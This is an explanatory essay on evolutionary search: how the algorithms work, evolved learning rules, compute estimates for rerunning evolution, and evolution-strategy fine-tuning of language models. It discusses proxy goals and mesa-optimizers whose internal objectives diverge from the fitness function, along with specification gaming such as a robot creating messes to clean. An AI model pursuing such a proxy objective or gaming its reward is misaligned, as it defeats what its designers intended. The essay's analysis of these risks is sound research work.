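# Evolutionary search as a way to build capable optimizers, and the goals that evolved systems end up with

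## What is evolutionary search, and when does it produce an optimizer?

Evolutionary search is a family of algorithms for finding good designs. A program keeps a population of candidates, which may be strings of bits, the weights of a neural network or pieces of computer code. It makes altered copies of them, scores each one, and lets the better-scoring candidates produce the next batch. John Holland introduced genetic algorithms, the best-known form of evolutionary search, in the 1970s, according to *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen.

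Natural evolution runs on a loosely similar loop, and it produced animals that learn and plan. Some researchers have proposed that an artificial version could also produce a generally capable system if run at a large enough scale. If it did, nobody would have written that system's goals. Selection acts on scores, and a system can score well while pursuing a different goal that happened to correlate with the score.

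### One generation with numbers

A simple evolutionary search might use a population of four strings, each six bits long. The fitness function (the coded rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score) counts the ones in a string. The program that computes this score is the evaluator. Here it is a line of code, but in other searches it may be a physics simulator, a benchmark or a judge. The algorithm keeps the two highest-scoring strings, copies each twice, and flips one randomly chosen bit in every copy.

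| Parent | Score | Fate | Children | Children's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101011 | 4 | kept | 111011, 001011 | 5, 3 |
| 110100 | 3 | kept | 111100, 110000 | 4, 2 |
| 010001 | 2 | dropped | none | |
| 000100 | 1 | dropped | none | |

The average score rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the best from 4 to 5. The whole rise in the average came from dropping the two poor strings, since the two survivors already averaged 3.5. The mutations cancelled out, with two helping and two hurting. But children inherit every bit that isn't mutated, so the next generation can build on the lucky flip in 111011. The algorithm used only the four scores and had no information about which bit mattered.

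Progress gets harder as strings approach the best score. A string with five ones has one flip that improves it and five that make it worse. Because this version discards the parents, the population can also lose a good string, so many algorithms let parents compete with their children. Algorithms also differ in how they select parents. Keeping only the top fraction makes the population converge quickly but reduces its diversity. Other methods choose the best string from a small random group, or draw parents with a probability that grows with their score.

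### The main families

Genetic algorithms work on strings of genes and usually add crossover, which splices parts of two parents into one child. Evolution strategies work on vectors of real numbers, such as the weights of a network. They sample noisy copies around a central vector and move the centre towards the copies that scored well. In genetic programming the candidates are programs, often written as syntax trees, and the evaluator tests each one by running it. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) matches each family to the problems it suits: evolution strategies to continuous problems with very many variables, genetic programming to cases where a readable program is wanted, and genetic algorithms to nearly anything that someone can encode. More recent systems use a language model to rewrite the programs.

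A population that keeps only its best candidates tends to converge on one mediocre solution. Archive-based methods guard against this by storing earlier candidates, including some that are not the current best, and choosing later parents from this archive. Novelty search, one such method, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from anything in the archive. Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best candidate for each kind of behaviour, so a slow crawler and a fast hopper can both survive.

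### What evolution does without, and what that costs

Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern neural networks, uses backpropagation to compute how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This requires an error function with a usable slope. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it can work on a fitness function with sudden jumps, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out, or on things that have no slope at all, such as a network's wiring plan. It also copes with late rewards. If a robot gets a single score after a thousand steps, evolutionary search can use that score without solving the hard problem of which steps earned it.

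Evolutionary search needs a large number of evaluations. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, used three methods to train a network of roughly 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. To reach about the same standard, their genetic algorithm used 62.5 million complete trials, their evolution strategy used one million, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, used 21.5 million time steps. The units do not convert exactly, but one trial takes many steps, so TRPO needed the least simulation of the three. Evolutionary algorithms need more because they get one number from each trial, while a backward pass gives one number per weight. Engineers can partly make up for this by spreading the trials over thousands of machines, since each trial is independent.

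Evolutionary search can closely resemble gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, as the number of parameters grows, an evolution strategy's update approaches the one obtained by nudging the parameters slightly and measuring the slopes. When the noise added to the parameters is small, this is close to gradient descent but takes more computation. With larger noise, the two methods differ.

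### A fixed gait and an evolved learning rule

Most products of evolutionary search are not optimizers. The string 111011 does nothing, and an evolved walking controller may be only a well-tuned reflex. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020) compares a reflex of this kind with a controller that changes during its own lifetime.

They used one evolution strategy on one four-legged simulated robot in two ways. In the static version the search set the 12,288 connection weights of the robot's network, and the weights then stayed put. In the other version every life began with random weights, and the search set only the rules by which each weight changed. The rules were Hebbian, meaning that a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins:

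Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two neurons. The search chose the five numbers η, A, B, C and D separately for every connection, which made 61,440 numbers in all. Fitness was the distance walked in 1,000 steps, averaged over an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg. The robot never received this score, or any other reward, while it walked.

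On the intact body, the fixed gait covered 1,604 units of distance and the learning rule covered 1,051. The fixed gait also went farther with the damaged right leg. But when Najarro and Risi damaged the left front leg, which neither version had encountered during the search, the fixed gait covered 68 units and the learning rule 452. These are the best individuals from a single run, and the learning rules varied a lot on the new damage, so the exact ratio means little. The pattern still makes sense, because learning takes time that a fixed answer saves when every life is similar, but it helps when lives differ in ways that no single answer covers.

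Changing weights don't prove that a network is learning, however. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) evolved similar rules for several simulated bodies. On the HalfCheetah running task, their best version scored about 7,400, against roughly 3,200 to 3,500 for ordinary static networks evolved by the same method. In one variant, the weights jumped early and then stayed nearly constant, and stopping the updates mid-run did little harm. In another, the weights oscillated throughout, with peaks at the same frequencies as the robot's movements, and stopping the updates caused a sharp drop in reward. These oscillating weights look more like a pattern generator that forms part of the gait than a record of experience. Recovery from damage that no ancestor met is better evidence of adaptation than changing weights alone.

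### Outer loop and inner loop

Any such case has two loops that run at different speeds. The outer loop is the search across generations, which in the robot's case adjusts the learning rules. The inner loop is the learning or planning that one candidate does while it runs. Bai and colleagues define the inner loop more broadly, as all interaction between an agent and its environment, but a reflex also interacts with its environment, so only the narrower definition distinguishes a reflex from a learner.

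The outer and inner loops can have different objectives. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations with gradient descent as the inner loop. Each network trained from scratch to recognize handwritten digits and to copy its own 100-bit genotype. Its accuracy on the digits determined how many offspring it had, and its copying errors became their mutations. During training, the network minimized a weighted sum of its errors on the two tasks. The genotype encoded the weight in that sum, so the outer loop was selecting the inner loop's objective, among other things.

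An evolved optimizer is a product of evolutionary search that itself searches, learns or plans. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" for a narrower case, a system found by an outer search that internally searches for options scoring high on its own objective. They call the outer search the "base optimizer". They judged that the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise were very poorly understood.

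### Four things that the word "goal" can mean

Suppose a team's intended objective is a simulated forager that keeps itself fed. Being well fed is awkward to measure, so the team uses a fitness function that counts the items the forager eats in a life of a thousand steps. If the simulator counts gravel as an item, a forager can score well by eating gravel even though it starves.

This gap is familiar to anyone who has run such a search. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the hypothetical case of a cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it cleans and so makes messes to clean. He also recalls a real case in which Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, and early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that scored by falling over. More search does not fix this problem. In a mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of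 Adaptation*, an agent generates variants of itself and keeps the one closest to the evaluator's target. If the target is wrong, extra variants bring the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, and its loss relative to the true optimum settles at a fixed amount above zero. This result follows almost directly from the model's setup, but it does distinguish how quickly a search reaches its target from whether the target is right.

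Effective selection pressure is everything that determines which candidates leave descendants. Suppose forager P eats 52 items but its mutated children average 20, while forager Q eats 48 and its children average 44. The fitness function ranks P first, but after a few generations most of the population will descend from Q. Selection favors surviving mutation because the search mutates everything it keeps, even though nobody coded a reward for it.

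The humanoid experiment shows the same effect. An evolution strategy raises the average score of many noisy copies of a network, so it favours weights that tolerate noise. Lehman and colleagues took ten similarly capable walking networks from each of three methods and perturbed their weights. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from the genetic algorithm or TRPO. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes a similar result in Avida, a platform on which small programs copy themselves. At high mutation rates, slow replicators that withstand mutation tend to beat faster but more fragile ones. Biologists can use "fitness" to cover both replication speed and robustness to mutation, but in computing the fitness function is only the coded rule, so robustness needs a separate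 name.

The remaining term is the forager's internal objective, the outcome that its own learning or planning works towards. If all the food in the simulated world is red, a forager that plans its way to red things eats exactly as much as one that plans its way to food, so their scores in that world can't distinguish them. Redness is then a proxy objective, which differs from the fitness function but was correlated with high fitness during the search. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red, and then encounters blue doors and red objects that are not doors. They use "outer alignment" for a match between the fitness function and what the designers intended, and "inner alignment" for a match between the internal objective and the fitness function. Their scheme has no separate term for Q's advantage over P, which is a reason to use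 four terms for evolved systems instead of three.

### Telling an internal objective from a habit

Watching the forager eat reveals little about whether it is an optimizer, because a reflex that turns it towards red and a plan to reach red look the same in an open field. Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that something can produce good results without optimizing, since the cap keeps water in the bottle but does no optimizing itself. They define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches among options and ranks them by an objective it represents. They leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

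It therefore takes several tests to build up the evidence. For a forager that evolved where food was red, the first test is to paint the food blue and scatter red pebbles. If the forager heads for the pebbles, it is following colour rather than food, though a reflex would do the same. The second test is to put a wall in front of a pebble, in a layout that none of its ancestors met, so that the only route to the pebble begins by leading away from it. A simple reflex would keep the forager pushing against the wall. If it instead takes the detour, and finds another when that one is closed, it is probably choosing its steps by where they lead. If the forager learns during its life, a third test is to leave it in the altered world for a while and measure whether it gets better with practice at reaching red things or at eating food.

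The best evidence on whether the forager is an optimizer would come from altering its network. Researchers could find the part that ranks the options, change it to favour blue instead of red, and test whether the forager now reaches blue things as skilfully as it used to reach red ones. The test has to include the detours, because a forager driven by a simple reflex would also go somewhere new if its colour detector were swapped.

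Najarro and Risi's robot copes with an injury that its ancestors never had, and its weights recover within a few steps after the experimenters set a third of them to zero. But its learning uses no reward, and nobody has located a part of it that ranks outcomes, so it is still unclear whether the robot adapts towards anything that counts as an objective. In Shvartzman and Ram's networks, we can read what the inner loop works towards, because the genotype decodes to source code that includes the weighting of the two tasks as a number.

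## Could evolutionary search reach general intelligence, and at what cost?

The main reason to think that evolutionary search could produce general intelligence, meaning roughly human ability across nearly all mental tasks, is that natural selection has already done it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same point decades earlier by comparing intelligence to flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly.

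In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that this reasoning conflates. Both start from the premise that, since evolution produced human intelligence, doing so can't have been extremely hard for evolution. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty is that engineers won't find it extremely hard either, whatever method they choose. That step requires an independent reason for confidence in engineers, and anyone confident enough in them doesn't need evolution as evidence. The conclusion of the argument from evolutionary algorithms is the narrower one that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection on a human timescale. Only this second argument supports evolutionary search as a method. It depends on whether intelligence was easy enough to evolve and on how much computing a rerun would take.

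### What people can learn from having evolved

In one hypothetical universe, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. In another, workable designs are so rare that evolution reaches one on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Civilisations in both universes will find that evolution produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, because civilisations exist only on planets where evolution produced such brains.

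How much the effect matters depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms and has to judge how the coin landed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some class. Everyone gets a room that low after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that existing is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely before the room number is considered, and the low room number exactly cancels this.

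The evolutionary argument looks very strong under the Self-Indication Assumption. The universe where intelligence evolves easily contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so we should favour it by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts the assumption should keep betting on easy evolution even if all the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that idea had any nonzero probability to begin with. It seems unwise to base an engineering forecast on a principle with these consequences. The Self-Sampling Assumption alone gives no such boost, so people who rely on it have to look for facts about Earth's history that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

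Convergent evolution suggests that complex learning isn't a fluke of the human line, once nervous systems exist. Observers will always find that each step towards their own intelligence happened at least once, however unlikely it was, but they needn't find that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One captive crow, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

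But all these animals inherited neurons, and whatever else in their biology made later brains possible, from the same ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether those traits arose by a lucky accident. Crow and octopus brains may also work on principles that don't scale up, much as a chess program can beat people at chess but do nothing else. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

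The timing of evolution gives mixed evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that stays habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion. He saw no reason for the two periods to match, so intelligence might typically take far less time to evolve than the habitable period, or far more. If it took far less, most civilisations would appear early, but ours appeared late. If it took far more, the few civilisations that arose would still do so before their planets became uninhabitable, as ours did. Carter concluded that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence.

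The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps were involved. A step is hard if its expected waiting time exceeds the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. Earth has roughly 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through. Among planets that complete all the steps while habitable, the share that finish that early is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven hard steps, which agrees with a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, about 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

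This bounds the number of hard steps, but any single step can still be arbitrarily improbable. Hanson compares the situation to someone who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we only hear about the successes, we can't distinguish a lock that takes a million years on average from one that takes ten hours. The model also assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is in place. It doesn't cover a case where nervous systems evolve quickly but usually in a form that can't scale, and the first form to evolve fills every niche.

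Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. I think most of the remaining doubt concerns the steps before the first nervous systems and those beyond crow-level intelligence, because the evidence from convergent evolution is strongest for the steps in between.

### The computing bill

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and giving each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons yields 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of this activity in one year means simulating the equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons at once. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed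 models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model. Models that lump neurons together might need only one to ten operations per second for each neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year, though their own inputs put the low end nearer 10³⁴.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar estimate. In a comment on *Superintelligence reading group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano rounded it to between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰. He guessed that a successful rerun of evolution might be worth $500 billion, which would buy about 10²⁰ in the same units. That left a shortfall of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude.

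The best-known later figure comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "evolution anchor" is the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation:

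- Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- Around 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at once, each performing about 10⁴ operations per second, which makes 10²⁵ per second in total.
- Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra uses nematodes because small animals have probably always done most of the world's neural computation. Today's 7 billion humans, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴ per second in total. That is comparable to the nematode total, but there were far fewer humans for nearly all of history. She gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her overall forecast. In a later draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used a thermodynamic approach and got 1.79 × 10⁴⁰, about a fifth of Cotra's estimate.

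Cotra's "lifetime anchor" is at the other extreme, counting only the computation in one human brain from birth to age 30. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, discusses it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. The table converts everything to total operations.

| Quantity | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain to age 30 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Largest published estimate for an AI training run | 5 × 10²⁶ |
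| All animal brains, thermodynamic estimate (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ |
| All animal brains (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| All animal brains (Shulman and Bostrom's inputs) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computing used in the largest training run. The computing used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gap would close in a little over 20 years, even if efficiency did not improve.

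Money would probably run out first. According to Byrnes, Cotra put the cost of 10²⁴ operations at about $10 million in 2019, so 10⁴¹ operations would cost $10²⁴. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* says her report allows for computing to get at most a million times cheaper over 50 years, and for better algorithms to cut the evolution anchor by at most a factor of 100,000. With both improvements in full, the search would still cost around $10 trillion. That is fifty times the report's spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP, which the post puts at $200 billion.

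### What could change the estimate

A directed search could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence and often worked against it, because large brains use energy and slow down maturation. Much of evolution went into things an engineer can skip, such as arms races between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that removing such inefficiencies could save many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25. Using Cotra's figure, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves the project far out of reach and saving 15 puts it within today's budgets, so the uncertainty about efficiency matters more than the exact number of worms.

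Sempere, however, gives a reason that rerunning evolution would take more computation. Brains respond to a world, so a rerun has to simulate the world as well as the neurons, just as training a Go program requires keeping track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the world must be, and his examples range from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

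The size of this omission depends on the size of the simulated brains. A private copy of Minecraft would add only 0.05% to the compute needed to simulate a human brain, but giving one to every nematode would multiply the compute required by 50 million. A shared or simpler world would need much less, and one reply in the forum discussion of Sempere's post suggests that the search might use fairly simple games played for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has shown that a simple world is enough, and the evolutionary precedent doesn't show it either, because the only known success happened in a very rich world.

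Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method in 2021. According to Scott Alexander's review of the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky expected Cotra's estimate to fail as earlier biological estimates had, and thought that new paradigms would probably make AI arrive sooner. He placed the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood, where an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its data. This implies that the evolution anchor is too high, but Cotra's figures for the two differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the range doesn't provide a usable replacement.

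One defence of the anchors is that they were meant to bound timelines, not pinpoint them, which is how Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy treats them in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Alexander's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that many of Cotra's assumptions held up but that her headline date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yudkowsky's objection weakens the evolution anchor more as a forecast of AI in general than as an estimate of the compute that evolutionary search would need. Engineers who find a better method would not need that much compute, but people who propose to rerun evolution have to explain how they would manage with less.

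### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes avoiding it with an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually fits them together. He lists more than fifty candidate components and says that even ambitious projects had combined only about six to thirteen.

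Clune's proposal has three pillars. The first is searching for architectures, the wiring plans of neural networks. The second is searching for the learning algorithms themselves, of which the evolved Hebbian rules in Najarro and Risi's robot are a small example. The third is generating the environments in which the learning takes place, including tasks, opponents and a sensible order of difficulty. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied part. Sempere's missing cost would also arise in generating them.

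Clune's main evidence is the history of machine learning. Researchers first wrote computer vision programs by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole system, which worked better. He expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. He takes evolution as proof that the approach can work, but accepts that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He describes the open problem as finding out what made evolution succeed and reproducing it with much less computation. His proposal is a research programme for finding the reductions in computation that Shulman and Bostrom couldn't quantify, so it doesn't lower the estimate by itself.

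### Is the outer loop too slow?

Byrnes doubts that the savings will be large enough. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he accepts that automated search will probably help build general AI by tuning settings such as learning rates. He rejects the stronger idea that an outer loop will do most of the design and produce a learning algorithm whose principles its operators don't understand.

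He starts by arguing that automated search is well suited to finding an image classifier, which runs in milliseconds and has to capture more detail about the world than anyone could write by hand. It is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms, which can take weeks to run and work by fairly simple general principles that people can discover. Human engineers wrote the well-known learning algorithms.

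The slow inner loop limits how much information the outer loop can gain. A candidate that starts with no knowledge needs time to learn about the world before anyone can score it properly. People take years, and Byrnes guesses that an early AI would need at least weeks or months. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates in parallel, keeps the best one and takes a month per generation. Choosing one out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, so ten years of searching yields about 1,200 bits, or 150 characters of text. A population of a million would only double that. Byrnes thinks programmers in this position would inspect the results and fix the algorithm themselves rather than wait.

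The search could avoid restarting if candidates started with built-in knowledge, but Byrnes thinks that the more a candidate knows at the start, the less selection favors learning. Biological evolution avoided this problem because the genome is under a gigabyte, too small to hold much knowledge, while the human neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections. He calls this argument the weakest part of his case. He also expects an evolved learner to run slowly, since a network built from matrix multiplications might have to imitate a sorting routine or a memory chip that ordinary code could use directly.

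Several commenters disagreed. One replied that designers could choose a network that suits their hardware, and expected a slowdown of well under tenfold for almost any useful algorithm. The same commenter thought weak progress in the field had raised the computation a fully automated approach would probably need from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10³³. Both figures are guesses, but they are much lower than Cotra's anchor. The first is 20 times the computation used in the largest training run, and the second is 2 million times.

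Other commenters pointed to GPT-3, a language model that can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody programmed that ability. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 couldn't keep extending its knowledge without further training. The example is also weaker evidence for evolutionary search than it seems, because GPT-3's outer loop was gradient descent, which gets far more information from each trial than evolutionary search does.

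The most direct challenge came from a commenter who accused Byrnes of ignoring research on evolving learning algorithms. The commenter cited AutoML-Zero, which evolves them from basic mathematical operations, and work by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that improves predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next. The commenter asked why evolving learning algorithms should be called absurd if evolution could reinvent that one.

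Byrnes replied that the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had supplied only the loss function, the formula that the learner minimizes, which he estimated contained at most 104 bits. To run the algorithm they found, he would first have to write probably thousands of lines of code based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning. The researchers had also designed their search language to be able to express existing algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was among the options from the start. And they could read the winning formula and explain why it worked.

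This is a stronger reply to the example from Co-Reyes and colleagues than to AutoML-Zero, which starts with much less human design. It also leaves open how long a useful test has to be. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a good fitness function might judge a candidate in far fewer operations than its brain would use in a lifetime. If short tests can predict long-run ability, the outer loop can run many more generations. A language model that writes the variations could also help by supplying knowledge that selection would otherwise have to build up bit by bit. Byrnes allowed that general AI might be only a few outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it. The search he thought infeasible was one that builds an opaque system with its own reward signals, without its makers even knowing that the system is doing reinforcement learning.

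## What has evolution built when it searches over network weights and learning rules?

Researchers have mainly used evolutionary search to find either the weights of a neural network, which produces a network that does a particular job, or the rule by which a network learns, which produces something that is itself an optimizer. Both approaches test how much a search can build when each trial returns little more than a score.

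### A slope from scores alone

Evolution strategies (ES) move a vector of weights towards whichever noisy copies of it scored well. Call the weights θ, the fitness function F and the size of the noise σ, and let ε be a vector of random numbers, one per weight, from the standard normal distribution. The method climbs the average score of the noisy copies, E[F(θ + σε)], rather than the score of θ itself. The slope of that average is

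∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The derivation starts with one noisy copy, x = θ + σε. The average score is the integral of F(x) times the probability density of x. Shifting θ changes the density but not F(x), so the method needs no derivative of F. A normal density is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²), so its derivative with respect to θ is the density times (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Substituting this into the derivative of the average score gives the formula.

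Suppose there is a single weight, σ = 0.1, and the copy with ε = +1 scores 12 while the copy with ε = −1 scores 10. Averaging score times noise gives (12 − 10)/2 = 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives a slope of 10. This is correct, because the score rose by 2 when the weight rose by 0.2.

The method suits large clusters because the workers communicate very little. Each worker draws its noise from a random seed that the others know, tests its copy and broadcasts one number. Every worker can then regenerate all the noise and compute the same update. Workers that train a shared network by backpropagation have to exchange gradients, which contain one number for every weight, and store intermediate results for the backward pass. ES needs little more memory than running the network.

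In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) on 1,440 processor cores to train a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. On Atari games, an hour of ES on 720 cores roughly matched a day of A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, though ES needed three to ten times as much data. Follow-up work used networks of at most a few million weights.

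### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

Noise seemed to rule out evolving much larger networks. Each score reflects random changes to all the weights at once, so a few scores give little information about any one weight. If fitness is a linear function of *d* weights and the population has *N* copies, the noise in the estimated gradient is about √(d/N) times as large as the true gradient. With seven billion weights and thirty copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large.

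In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Thirty altered copies of the model per step were enough, whereas earlier work often used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on average.

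*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) offers an explanation. Most directions in which a language model's weights can move have almost no effect on the task. The scores give ES no information about these directions, so it takes a random walk along them, which does little harm. The paper's theory predicts that the squared distance travelled grows as α²*dT*/*N*, where α is the step size, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the population size. For the paper's experiment, with α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and about four billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all the movement was therefore what random scores would have produced, and only a tiny part of it was useful learning.

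Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found the same thing using a different method. When they undid the smallest weight changes in models trained by ES, up to 93% of all changes in some models, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They also found that larger models can be trained with fewer copies. Cutting the population of copies from 64 to 16 lowered training reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-weight model and by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-weight model.

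EGGROLL, the method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made larger populations practical. A full noise matrix for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries. EGGROLL builds it by multiplying one random column by one random row, which takes 8,192 numbers. All the copies of the network can then share the large multiplication by the original weights, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. The method runs at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. Each noise matrix is very restricted, but the update adds up many of them, so it can still change the layer in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at this width the shortcut adds about 0.1% to the sampling variance when fitness is locally linear.

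### Does it beat reinforcement learning?

ES is usually compared with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues reported that ES did much better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though they tuned the reinforcement learning runs separately for each model and used one fixed setting for ES. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with the same ES code on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. The table gives accuracy on Countdown, the task most of these studies use.

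| Study | Model | ES (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* | RWKV-7, 1.5B | 35 | 23 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 78.6 | 74.5 |

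On the Llama model, the ES scores in the two studies were within two points of each other, while GRPO's score more than doubled in the second. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, but GRPO's score nearly quadrupled. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from weak reinforcement learning runs. Hoy and colleagues did find ES ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 steps, but by 1.5 to 5 points.

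The EGGROLL result depends on the choice of model. RWKV is a recurrent network that uses little memory per answer, so one graphics processor could generate 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL and only 64 under GRPO. On ordinary transformer models, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight RWKV model from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. GRPO ran out of memory at that size, so it has no score for comparison.

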